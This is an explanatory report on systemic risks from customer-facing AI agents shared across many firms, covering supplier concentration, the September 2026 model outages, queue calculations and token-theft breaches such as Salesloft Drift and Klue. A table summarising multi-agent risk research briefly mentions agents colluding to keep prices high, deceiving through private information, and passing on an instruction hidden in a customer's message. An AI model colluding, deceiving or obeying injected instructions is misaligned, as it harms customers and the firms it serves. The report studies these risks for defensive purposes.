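# Systemic risks of customer-facing AI agents used by many firms

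## What are customer-facing AI agents, and when does their failure become systemic?

A customer-facing AI agent is a language model connected to a firm's systems by software, so that it can talk to the firm's customers and take actions for them, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. The language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to generate replies to the text it receives. Few firms build all of this themselves. A hotel may buy an agent from a specialist company. That company rents the model from a developer, which may run it in another company's data centres. Many other firms depend on the same few companies, so one fault can affect many of them at once.

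Suppose, as an example to use throughout, that an airline cancels an evening flight. Its agent moves a passenger to the next morning and refunds the fee for a seat upgrade. The passenger booked a hotel room in a package with the flight, so the airline's agent sends the new arrival date to the hotel's agent, which changes the reservation. Meanwhile, the passenger has asked their card issuer to recover the upgrade fee, and the issuer's agent opens a claim. The airline and the hotel bought their agents from the same supplier and keep their customer records on the same platform. The card issuer built its own agent and keeps its own records, but its agent may well use the same underlying model as the other two.

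### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an agent by a loop of planning, acting and observing. In the planning step, the model receives its instructions and the state of the task, and produces text that sets out what to do next. Software called the harness turns that text into an action, such as a query to a booking system. The result comes back to the model as new text, and the loop starts again. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools or to a memory. Reid and colleagues use "planning" as shorthand for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

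The airline's agent might fetch the passenger's booking on its first pass through the loop, get a list of free seats on the second, and confirm a seat on the morning flight on the third, then write a message to the passenger on the last. Each pass builds on the text that earlier passes returned. If the first pass fetches the wrong booking, the agent can complete every later step correctly and still change the wrong person's flight.

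Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent can act. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy does harm only when somebody relies on the answer, whereas an agent can pay out the money itself. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents. Firms limit the danger by keeping human staff available to take over. In the system that Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, the agent handles queries on its own and passes a case to staff when confidence is low. This safeguard depends on accurate confidence estimates, and Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common weaknesses of language models, along with invented answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording.

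### The four layers beneath one firm's agent

The bottom layer is computing, which most firms rent from cloud providers. The second is the model, which runs on that computing. The third is the agent supplier, a company that sells ready-made or managed agents, usually built on a model it did not train. The fourth is the shared customer system, a platform that holds many firms' customer records, tickets, bookings or payments, which their agents read and update. The hotel in the example chose its supplier and its customer system. It may never have considered the model or the computing, because the supplier chose the model and the model's developer chose the data centres.

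Concentration is easiest to measure in the cloud market. Firms worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services took 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was 61%, compared with 62% a year earlier, even though Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three.

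The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon each supplied 30–40% of basic computing services in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google supplied 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, partly because of fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds. Even large customers that use several clouds tend to spend most of their money with one. These figures cover all cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to where customer-facing agents run.

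The evidence on models comes mostly from counts of products. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents at the end of 2025, and nearly all of them relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues say this dependence could become a single point of failure through outages, price changes or safety regressions in a new version. Their index counts products rather than conversations, so a little-used product weighs as much as a widely used one. It also includes only general-purpose agents, which leaves out suppliers whose agents only do customer service.

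Interviews with development teams support this. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found closed, proprietary models in 17 of the 20 cases they studied between April and November 2025. However, they recruited some of the teams through their own professional networks.

Finance has the best survey data. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of firms in the industry use OpenAI's models, 57% use Google's and 35% use Anthropic's, while the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80% of the industry. The model shares total 168%, so many firms must use more than one developer. In an older survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three providers made up 73% of all the cloud providers that firms reported and 44% of the model providers.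 The two surveys use different measures, so they do not show a trend, but the Bank has planned a new edition of its survey for 2026. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* also describes joint work with industry on concentration among outside model providers.

A second model sometimes protects a firm when the first one fails, but less often than the share of agents with several models would suggest. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. The teams they interviewed did so to save money on simple tasks or to combine speech with text. Some kept an old model running because the new version broke their workflows. Teams fit their prompts and tests to one model's behavior, so a firm that wants to switch models during an outage has to prepare beforehand.

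Figures for the two upper layers measure firms' dependence on suppliers better than concentration among those suppliers. Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade in agents, from suites such as Microsoft Copilot Studio to vendors that sell bespoke customer-service agents and send engineers into the buyer's firm, but they give no market shares. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, third parties had implemented a third of all AI uses, up from 17% two years before. That figure covers AI of every kind and doesn't show how many firms bought from the same seller.

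Staufer and colleagues found that 8 of 13 agents for business use act through connections to customer-relationship software, which give them access to customer records. The finding does not show how many firms' agents use the same platform.

The layers are also linked. HubSpot's Breeze agents, one of the products in the index, run only on OpenAI's models, so choosing this supplier also determines the model. Two hotels with rival suppliers can still depend on the same company one layer down. Some companies also operate in several layers. Anthropic, a model developer, and Salesforce, which sells both customer systems and agents, each held 2% of the cloud market in Synergy's ranking.

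### When a failure counts as systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it from the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off others, to the law the European Union passed after the 2008 financial crisis. That law describes systemic risk as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. A much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of individual parts. Schwarcz emphasizes the mechanism, in which an event causes successive losses along a chain of institutions.

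For firms in general, systemic risk is the risk that a failure impairs a large part of a system of firms and not only the firm where it began. A large loss alone does not make a failure systemic. If the airline's agent misapplies a refund rule and pays out $50 million too much, the airline suffers badly, but the hotel and the card issuer carry on as before. Economists would call this effect idiosyncratic. But if a fault at the supplier makes the agents of four hundred hotels lose bookings on the same night, stranded guests cannot simply walk to the next hotel, because it has the same problem. Each hotel may lose little, but the total harm is greater than their separate losses would suggest.

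Hacker and colleagues list such collective harm as one of four features of systemic risk. The others are the scale of the damage, the chance that it is irreversible, and a complexity that lets failures spread in ways nobody fully predicts. These features don't set a threshold for when a failure becomes systemic. How long the fault lasts and what firms can fall back on matter as much as how many firms it affects. For example, losing agents for an hour at four hundred hotels is a nuisance if reception staff can answer the telephone, but more serious if the hotels have let those staff go.

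Researchers also disagree about whether agents must interact for a risk to count as systemic. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) covers only harm that emerges from interaction between agents, which would exclude an outage that stops a thousand agents that have never interacted. Hacker and colleagues would include that outage, since the first of their four levels of systemic risk is the failure of one widely adopted model and the second is the simultaneous failure of several. This broader definition fits customer service better. Banks lend to each other, so one bank's failure hurts its creditors, but a hotel and an airline may have no connection except the suppliers they share.

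### Three routes from one fault to many firms

The first route is a common cause, such as an outage at the supplier that stops both the airline's and the hotel's agents. An attacker who steals the supplier's access tokens, the digital credentials that let software into another company's system without a password, could also enter both firms' records at once. The agents could also keep running but make the same mistake on the same kind of case. Researchers try to measure this possibility in work on "monoculture", the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar models.

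A fault can also spread from agent to agent. The airline's agent sends the hotel's agent the wrong arrival date, the hotel's agent releases the room, and the passenger disputes the charge. The card issuer's agent must then process a claim caused by the airline's error, even though the card issuer shares no supplier or customer system with the airline or the hotel.

Simultaneous action can cause a systemic failure even when no agent is at fault. For example, if a storm grounds two hundred flights, the agents of a dozen airlines might request the same few hotel rooms within seconds. Each agent does what its owner wants, but together they send the booking system a month's traffic in a minute.

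Some of these routes fit the field's best-known classification better than others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. The paper also gives a non-exhaustive list of seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

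| Risk factor | Meaning in Hammond and colleagues | How it could appear in the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | The card issuer's agent cannot see that the airline has already refunded the fee, and refunds it again |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group | A new version of the model alters how both the airline's and the hotel's agents apply refund rules |
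| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of those who deploy agents, favour undesirable behaviour | Firms keep the agents that close cases fastest, including cases that needed a person |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to each other produce feedback loops | Agents repeat failed requests, which slows the booking system and makes more requests fail |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises or establish trust | The hotel's agent has no means of checking that a notice of cancellation is genuine |
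| Emergent agency | A group shows goals or capabilities that no member has alone | No obvious counterpart in so small a case |
| Multi-agent security | Systems of many agents open new ways to attack | An instruction hidden in a passenger's message passes from the airline's agent to the hotel's |

Common causes of failure belong mainly under network effects. Hammond and colleagues argue that few leading models exist because they are expensive to build, so many agents will run on similar models and inherit the same weaknesses. Stolen credentials fit more closely under multi-agent security. The spread of errors along a chain of agents is also a network effect, and simultaneous action by agents falls under destabilising dynamics.

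The failure modes fit less well. A scramble for hotel rooms looks like conflict, and a garbled arrival date looks like miscoordination. But when two agents stop responding because their model is down, it isn't useful to call that a failure to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some risks depend on agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives.

### What firms had deployed by mid-2026

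When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the taxonomy in *New Report* in February 2025, it said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues still found little deliberate interaction between agents. They describe two main uses in industry. Some agents help a firm's staff write code, do research or arrange meetings. Others serve people outside the firm and have a narrow task and strict limits. A typical one answers customers' questions from a handbook of procedures and declines to answer when it finds no relevant source.

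Some of these outward-facing systems contain several agents in a simple arrangement, where a router agent reads the query and passes it to a specialist agent with all of the original context. Often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect different agents across several business functions. This makes the message from the airline's agent to the hotel's the least typical part of the flight example, and the shared supplier the most typical.

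This picture is based on consultations with selected firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that sell agents. The acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice, which is too few to show how common the pattern is. An earlier survey by Pan and colleagues supports the main point. It found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and only 8% mainly served other software rather than people. Staufer and colleagues, by contrast, found business platforms whose agents can run from trigger to finished task with no human involved. However, they rated the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily set up, and firms may well choose a more limited one.

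If this picture is right, agents can already fail together through common causes, which require no connection between them. Failure spreads from agent to agent only through links, which few firms have built on purpose but which can also arise unplanned. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both read and write, and they report that agents inside one organisation already interact through shared documents and calendars. Customers have also begun to bring their own agents, such as the open-ended assistant OpenClaw, which appear as "users" of firms' customer services. A passenger who sends one to argue with an airline's agent about a cancelled flight has connected the two, and the airline may not know it.

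## What happens when a model or data centre that many firms rely on fails?

An outage is the simplest common-cause failure. When the model stops returning text, an airline's AI agent cannot rebook anyone, even if the booking system works normally. The airline then has to wait, switch to another model or ask its staff to take over. Three of the best-known AI services failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, so firms that had planned to switch had fewer alternatives.

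### Three outages in one morning

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic confirmed errors on requests to three of its Claude models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops Grok, put its own failure at 6:30. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed more than an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the cause each company gave.

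| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Service recovered | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue, not described further |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. for the first fault, 9:55 a.m. for the whole incident | A routing error |

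The end of the OpenAI incident is the least certain of these times. OpenAI said it fixed the routing error after 34 minutes, but later recorded a second period of errors. The monitoring service Pulsetic's copy of the status entry, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), closes at 9:55, while ITPro gives the end time as 9:15.

How long all three services were down together depends on which errors are counted. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' timelines and found an overlap of 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes.

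For customer-facing agents the overlap may have been smaller still. A firm's agent sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, rather than through the ChatGPT website. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both listed their APIs among the failed services, whereas OpenAI listed only ChatGPT and Codex. An airline's agent that could switch from Claude to an OpenAI model might therefore have kept working. Duke University's technicians, however, warned of trouble in any application that relied on OpenAI's models. Their log, Duke IT's *AI* (2026), is a rare record from an organisation that saw two of its suppliers fail on the same morning, but it does not separate the API from the other services.

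Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many internet companies, told ITPro that its services were running normally and that any report to the contrary was wrong. Microsoft's public status page for its Azure cloud showed no broad incident, and neither Amazon nor Google reported cloud downtime. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic pointed to an outside supplier in comments to WIRED. Some users complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident. The remaining explanations are coincidence, as CircleID observes, or a dependency that public status pages don't show. Coincidence is plausible because outages of a single service are common, although Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to fail at once.

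### The lease in Memphis

Claude and Grok are less independent than they appear on a list of suppliers, because Anthropic has rented computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns Grok, since May 2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity across two data centres in the Memphis area, Colossus and Colossus II, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's share offering (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

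The Memphis outage may also have brought down Claude. SpaceXAI apologized that day to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). A Chinese-language article by 杨 (Yang), *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, reports that construction work had hit a power line and that the failure affected Anthropic and Google, which both rent capacity from SpaceX. The article draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*.

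Anthropic has not confirmed this, and the timing is inconclusive. Claude's errors appear seven minutes before Grok's in the companies' records, but companies often post such notices some time after a fault begins. Claude also recovered 51 minutes before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work to its other suppliers or because the two faults were unrelated.

The two services may not share a building. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the older site because it had trouble connecting that site to its other data centres. Separate buildings can still depend on the same power supply. But even if a problem at the Memphis site explains Claude's outage, there is no evidence linking OpenAI's outage to the site.

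Whatever the answer, the lease means that a hotel that keeps Grok as a reserve for Claude may have part of both services running at one site, even though it has contracts with two companies. The hotel could not tell from reading about the lease which of its requests go to Memphis on a given day. Anthropic spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX with software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, so the loss of one site should remove only part of its capacity. But Forlini also reports Anthropic has warned investors that the three big cloud companies compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. If a site failed, Anthropic might therefore find little spare capacity elsewhere.

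Yang reports that the first two Memphis sites opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment usual at large cloud companies, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster of chips. SpaceX has since begun to add reserve power and cooling.

A confirmed case of failure at a supplier's supplier came six weeks earlier. On 23 July, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had errors for much of a 6-hour, 42-minute period. In its own account, OpenAI (2026) traced the fault to an unnamed infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system wrongly included some network devices in a routine job. The job removed the routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. Engineers steered traffic away from the region, and the provider reversed the change. Then the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on in other regions and blocked legitimate requests, causing a second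 wave of errors.

### When a government removes a model

Firms can also lose access to a working model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

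Such a loss requires a different kind of backup. The airline can ask passengers to call back later during a three-hour outage, but not for 19 days. It does have time to test a replacement, which could be another Anthropic model because the order covered only two of them. The airline would still have to adapt its prompts and tests before the replacement handled refunds.

The US Department of War's move away from Anthropic gives an idea of how long a full switch can take. The department had broken with Anthropic about three months before the order, in a dispute over military uses of Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026), and it promised not to depend on a single provider again. Even with a strong motive and a great deal of money, it may still have had up to a third of the work left after three months. Most firms would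 probably need less time, because military systems are harder to change than a hotel's booking assistant.

It is unclear how many customer-facing agents ran on the two models, or whether customers noticed. Accounts of the September outages by ITPro, Ticong, CircleID and Xinhua also name no firm whose customer service stopped, although the trouble began at 9:23 a.m. in New York and 2:23 p.m. in London. A Forrester analyst told ITPro that short interruptions can cause cascading effects across teams and customer channels, but gave no example from that day. *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), a press release about who answers the phone when an AI tool stops, gives no example from that day either. It was issued by Backspace Technologies, a South African telecoms company that sells telephone services and so has a commercial interest in the question.

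Firms rarely publish their waiting times, so the lack of reported cases doesn't prove that nothing happened. Without those cases, any estimate of the harm has to rely on calculation.

### How three hours can become 32

Suppose customers contact the firms in one sector 10,000 times an hour. On a normal day, agents resolve 7,000 of these contacts and pass the other 3,000 to staff, who can handle up to 3,600.

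Then every agent stops for three hours. All 10,000 contacts go to the staff, and 6,400 people join the queue each hour:

3 × (10,000 − 3,600) = 19,200 people waiting

When the agents return, they take their usual 7,000 contacts an hour again. If everyone in the queue still needs a person, the staff must clear it while they also handle 3,000 new cases an hour. That leaves them time for 600 people from the queue each hour:

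19,200 ÷ (3,600 − 3,000) = 32 hours

A three-hour outage is realistic. Claude was down for nearly that long on 3 September, and Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) shows another Claude incident, on 24 August, that stayed open for 3 hours and 24 minutes. But most incidents cause errors on only some requests, so a total stop is a pessimistic assumption.

The result depends far more on spare staff than on the size of the queue. Only the number of contacts that staff can handle varies in the table.

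| Staff capacity per hour | People waiting after three hours | Hours to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 20,100 | 67 |
| 3,600 | 19,200 | 32 |
| 4,500 | 16,500 | 11 |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 4 |

The queue is less than 5% shorter in the second row than in the first, but it takes less than half as long to clear. A firm that cuts its staff to just above what it needs on an ordinary day saves money but takes much longer to clear the queue after an outage.

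Several assumptions make the 32-hour estimate too high. Some people give up waiting, and if 40% of the queue did so, the rest would take about 19 hours. The agents can also help clear the queue once they are working again, because most of those waiting had simple questions. If the agents resolved their usual 70% of the queue, 5,760 people would still need a person, and the staff would finish in under ten hours.

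Staff could do better still by choosing whom to serve first. Only 9,000 of the 30,000 contacts during the outage need a person, and staff can handle 10,800 in three hours. If they could pick out those 9,000, they would leave only simple cases for the agent. But the agent normally does this sorting, so the firm would need another method that works without the model, such as a telephone menu.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. People who cannot get through call again, which lengthens the queue. Cases can also become harder to resolve during the wait. For example, a passenger who could have taken a seat on the morning flight may need a hotel room by the evening. The example also treats the sector's staff as one pool, but an airline's idle staff cannot answer a hotel's phones, so some firms would recover within hours while others took days.

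The example also assumes that every agent depends on the failed model. If only some do, the staff may cope. They can take 600 extra cases an hour, about 8.6% of what the agents normally resolve, so no queue forms if the failure stops less than that share of the agents' work. If it stops half, 8,700 people are waiting after three hours and the staff need 14.5 hours to reach them all. Concentration among model providers therefore harms customers when a model fails, because the same fault at a provider with a twentieth of the market would cause no queue, provided that firms could share staff.

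### CrowdStrike as a measure of size

A faulty software update in July 2024 shows how much damage a shared supplier's failure can do. The security company CrowdStrike sent the update to Windows computers that ran its protection software, causing them to crash. Microsoft, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was still large because many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

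Parametrix, which models and insures losses from cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. In *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), it expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that. The loss figure is modelled rather than taken from company accounts, and it omits smaller firms and other countries. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, reported a cost of about $500 million.

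CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Delta needed days to recover because technicians had to repair many machines by hand and its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes. As in the queue above, most of the harm came after the supplier had fixed the original fault.

A model outage should usually cost less than CrowdStrike's update did. When the model comes back, every agent that uses it can restart without a technician's visit, and staff can still use the booking system in the meantime. CrowdStrike's update also stopped the computers that staff needed. The costs would be closer if a firm no longer had enough people to do the agents' work, or if its agents did more than talk to customers. An airline that relied on agents to rebook passengers and schedule crews could struggle to catch up, as Delta did.

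### When a second provider helps

A second provider helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If each is down 1% of the time, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both rely on something that fails 0.1% of the time, such as a power line or a network, those failures alone will stop both for nearly nine hours a year. That is about ten times as much joint downtime as independent failures cause, even though the shared part is down only a tenth as much as either provider. A firm therefore gains more from a second provider that uses different data centres than from one with a better record that uses the same ones.

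The other condition is that the second provider has enough spare capacity for the first provider's customers. Switching may therefore work for one firm but not for all of them at once. In the sector above, suppose that two providers each serve half of the agents' 7,000 contacts an hour, and that each could handle 4,200. One hotel that switches when the first provider fails adds very little load. But if every firm switches, the second provider can at best serve 4,200 of the 7,000 contacts an hour and turn the rest away. The staff then face 6,600 people after three hours and need 11 hours to clear the queue, compared with 14.5 hours if nobody had switched.

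Without such order, firms that switch can overload the new provider, which may then respond slowly or fail altogether, even for firms that never used the first provider. For example, OpenAI has reported that a change to its settings sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity, and requests failed for about 40 minutes although the rest of the capacity was still there. Software that switches firms automatically could create such a surge within seconds.

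It is less certain that a surge of customers from one provider has ever brought down another. Some users of the social network X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok on 3 September overwhelmed ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and nobody has produced traffic figures to support this. Earlier in 2026, Claude failed during a campaign that urged people to leave ChatGPT, and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* linked the outage to the campaign. Those people switched chatbots over several days. Agents that switch during an outage would arrive much faster, but their traffic might be small compared with the provider's other traffic.

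A second provider is most useful when a fault is confined to one company and most of that company's customers do not switch at once. It also helps with a withdrawal like the one in June, because providers have days to add capacity and firms have days to adjust their prompts. It does not help with mistakes that both models make while they are working.

Even then, the switch to the reserve model has to work. Ticong recommends that firms test this before any outage by removing their main model from a task and checking that they can finish it with the reserve, without new access or rebuilt prompts. The airline would check that its second model can open the same bookings, follow the same refund rules and pick up a conversation halfway through. The test takes little effort and will catch a missing permission. It will not show whether the second provider has enough capacity if a thousand other firms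 switch too, because during the test those firms are still using the first provider.

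## How can one compromised integration expose hundreds of firms?

A second model does not protect the airline and the hotel if someone breaks into the company that supplies both their agents. That company has standing permission to access both firms' systems, and perhaps those of several hundred other clients.

### How a supplier gets standing access

Firms grant this permission through an integration, a standing connection that lets one company's software act inside another system. Most integrations use OAuth. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes OAuth in its *Cybersecurity Alert* as a standard way to give an outside application access without sharing a login.

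To connect the hotel's new agent, an administrator logs in to the customer system, reads the list of permissions the agent needs, and approves it. The customer system then issues an access token to the supplier, which stores it. When a guest writes, the supplier's software sends the token with each request, and the customer system carries out the request even if no one at the hotel is present. Because access tokens often expire within hours, the system usually also issues a longer-lived refresh token. The supplier exchanges this for new access tokens, so one approval can keep the connection open for years.

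The customer system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but usually not who sent it. A thief with a copy of the token therefore has all of the agent's permissions. Strong staff passwords and codes sent to a phone don't prevent this, because they protect the login page and the thief doesn't need to log in. Microsoft (2026) studied a year of such thefts and found that the activity often looked just like the integration's normal traffic and set off none of the usual sign-in alarms.

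A supplier that holds tokens for many clients concentrates their risk in rare, large breaches, even if it is as secure as they are. Suppose each of 700 hotels has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. About seven hotels suffer one in a typical year, and a year with more than 20 is extremely rare. Now suppose the hotels' own defences are perfect, but they share a supplier that has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes them all. The long-run average is still seven hotels a year, but on average 99 years in every 100 have no victims and one has 700.

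Each additional supplier adds to the risk. If a hotel has 20 such suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in per year, there is an 18% chance each year that at least one of them exposes the hotel's records. A large supplier may well be more likely to suffer a break-in than a hotel, because a thief gains far more from it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best-documented case began with a customer-facing agent called Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift talks to visitors on firms' websites and turns the conversations into sales leads in Salesforce, a shared customer system (Krebs on Security, 2025).

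Salesloft said an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service where developers store code, from March to June 2025. It said the intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the tokens for customers' integrations (CyberScoop, *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*). The company did not explain at the time how the intruder got into either system.

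Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens between at least 8 and 18 August to export large volumes of data from many firms' Salesforce systems. The data included customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. The thief then searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The researchers judged that the thief was mainly after these credentials. Support cases are a likely place to find them because customers sometimes paste a key or password into a message when asking for help.

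The thief automated the work. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes an attack on one US firm in which the first suspicious login, the queries, a bulk export request and an apparent attempt to hide the traces all took place within a minute. Software from the security company Darktrace suggested disabling the account, but the firm's settings required a person to confirm.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Google said the attacks then stopped, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Because every client used the same integration, this cut off the thief's access to all of them at once. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

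The revocation did not cover everything the thief had taken. Salesloft had said only customers who linked Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Google reported that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A firm that had linked Drift only to its email therefore had little reason to act until 19 days after the thief first used those tokens. Some customers also managed their own connection keys, which Salesloft could not replace.

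Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop and Cybersecurity Dive that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), while Salesforce said a small number of customers were affected. The true number is uncertain because many firms may have been affected without announcing it, and others may have found no sign of theft.

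The thief took the tokens from the supplier's cloud storage, so the breach did not depend on tricking the chatbot or on any error by Drift's model. An ordinary contact form with the same permissions, from a supplier with the same weaknesses, would have exposed the same records. AI mattered only because it was the reason firms connected the product to their systems.

### Gainsight, Klue and Fireworks AI

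Three months later, thieves entered Salesforce systems through Gainsight, whose software helps firms keep their customers. More than 1,000 organisations had the integration, and the attack affected over 200 of them, according to CPO Magazine's *Third-Party Breach Hits Salesforce via Gainsight App Integrations, Impacting Over 200 Organizations*. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reports only that the breach may have reached over 200 Salesforce instances, the separate copies of the system that customers use.

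TechRadar also traces the attack to the tokens stolen from Salesloft. If so, the Drift theft was a cascade as well as a common-cause failure, because it exposed another supplier, whose clients could then lose data even if they had never used Drift.

The next large case involved Klue, which gives sales teams information about their competitors. In June 2026 an intruder used an old Klue credential to obtain clients' tokens and copied their data over two days. Klue had created the credential to test an integration and left it active after abandoning the integration, according to an investigation by the security company Huntress described in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). The incident reportedly affected 195 of Klue's clients. About two dozen had come forward when SecurityWeek published *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked*.

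Many of those clients, including Huntress, were security companies, so expertise did not protect them from a supplier's mistake. The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* reports that hackers took the contact details of the password manager's customers and the contents of their support conversations, although LastPass's own infrastructure was intact. Another victim, Cresta, sells AI agents for contact centres.

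Klue's clients also depended on it to tell them about the theft. Its first general alert, on 13 June, did not identify the affected clients. Three days later, some Huntress employees received emails from the extortionists, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*.

In October 2026 a similar failure occurred at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Fireworks found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the effects on three clients. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. At Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, the attacker reached transcripts of conversations with its AI. These came from fewer than 1% of customers' workspaces, according to *Notion Customer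 Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

The third client, the coding-tool company Cursor, suffered a further attack when credentials in the records of its agents' work led to tampering with a software extension it made available to users. Google had feared a similar second step after Drift, but its investigators had seen no further use of the stolen credentials when CyberScoop asked in August 2025. Firms that keep full records of what their agents read and did may be storing the same kind of secrets that the Salesforce support cases contained.

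| Supplier and date | Connected product | Possible reach | Public confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | AI chat agent for sales | Over 700 organisations | 22 by September 2025 |
| Gainsight, November 2025 | Software for keeping customers | Over 200 Salesforce instances | None of the firms that the attackers named, in early reports |
| Klue, June 2026 | Information on competitors | 195 clients, reportedly | About two dozen |
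| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Hosting for AI models | At least three companies | Three |

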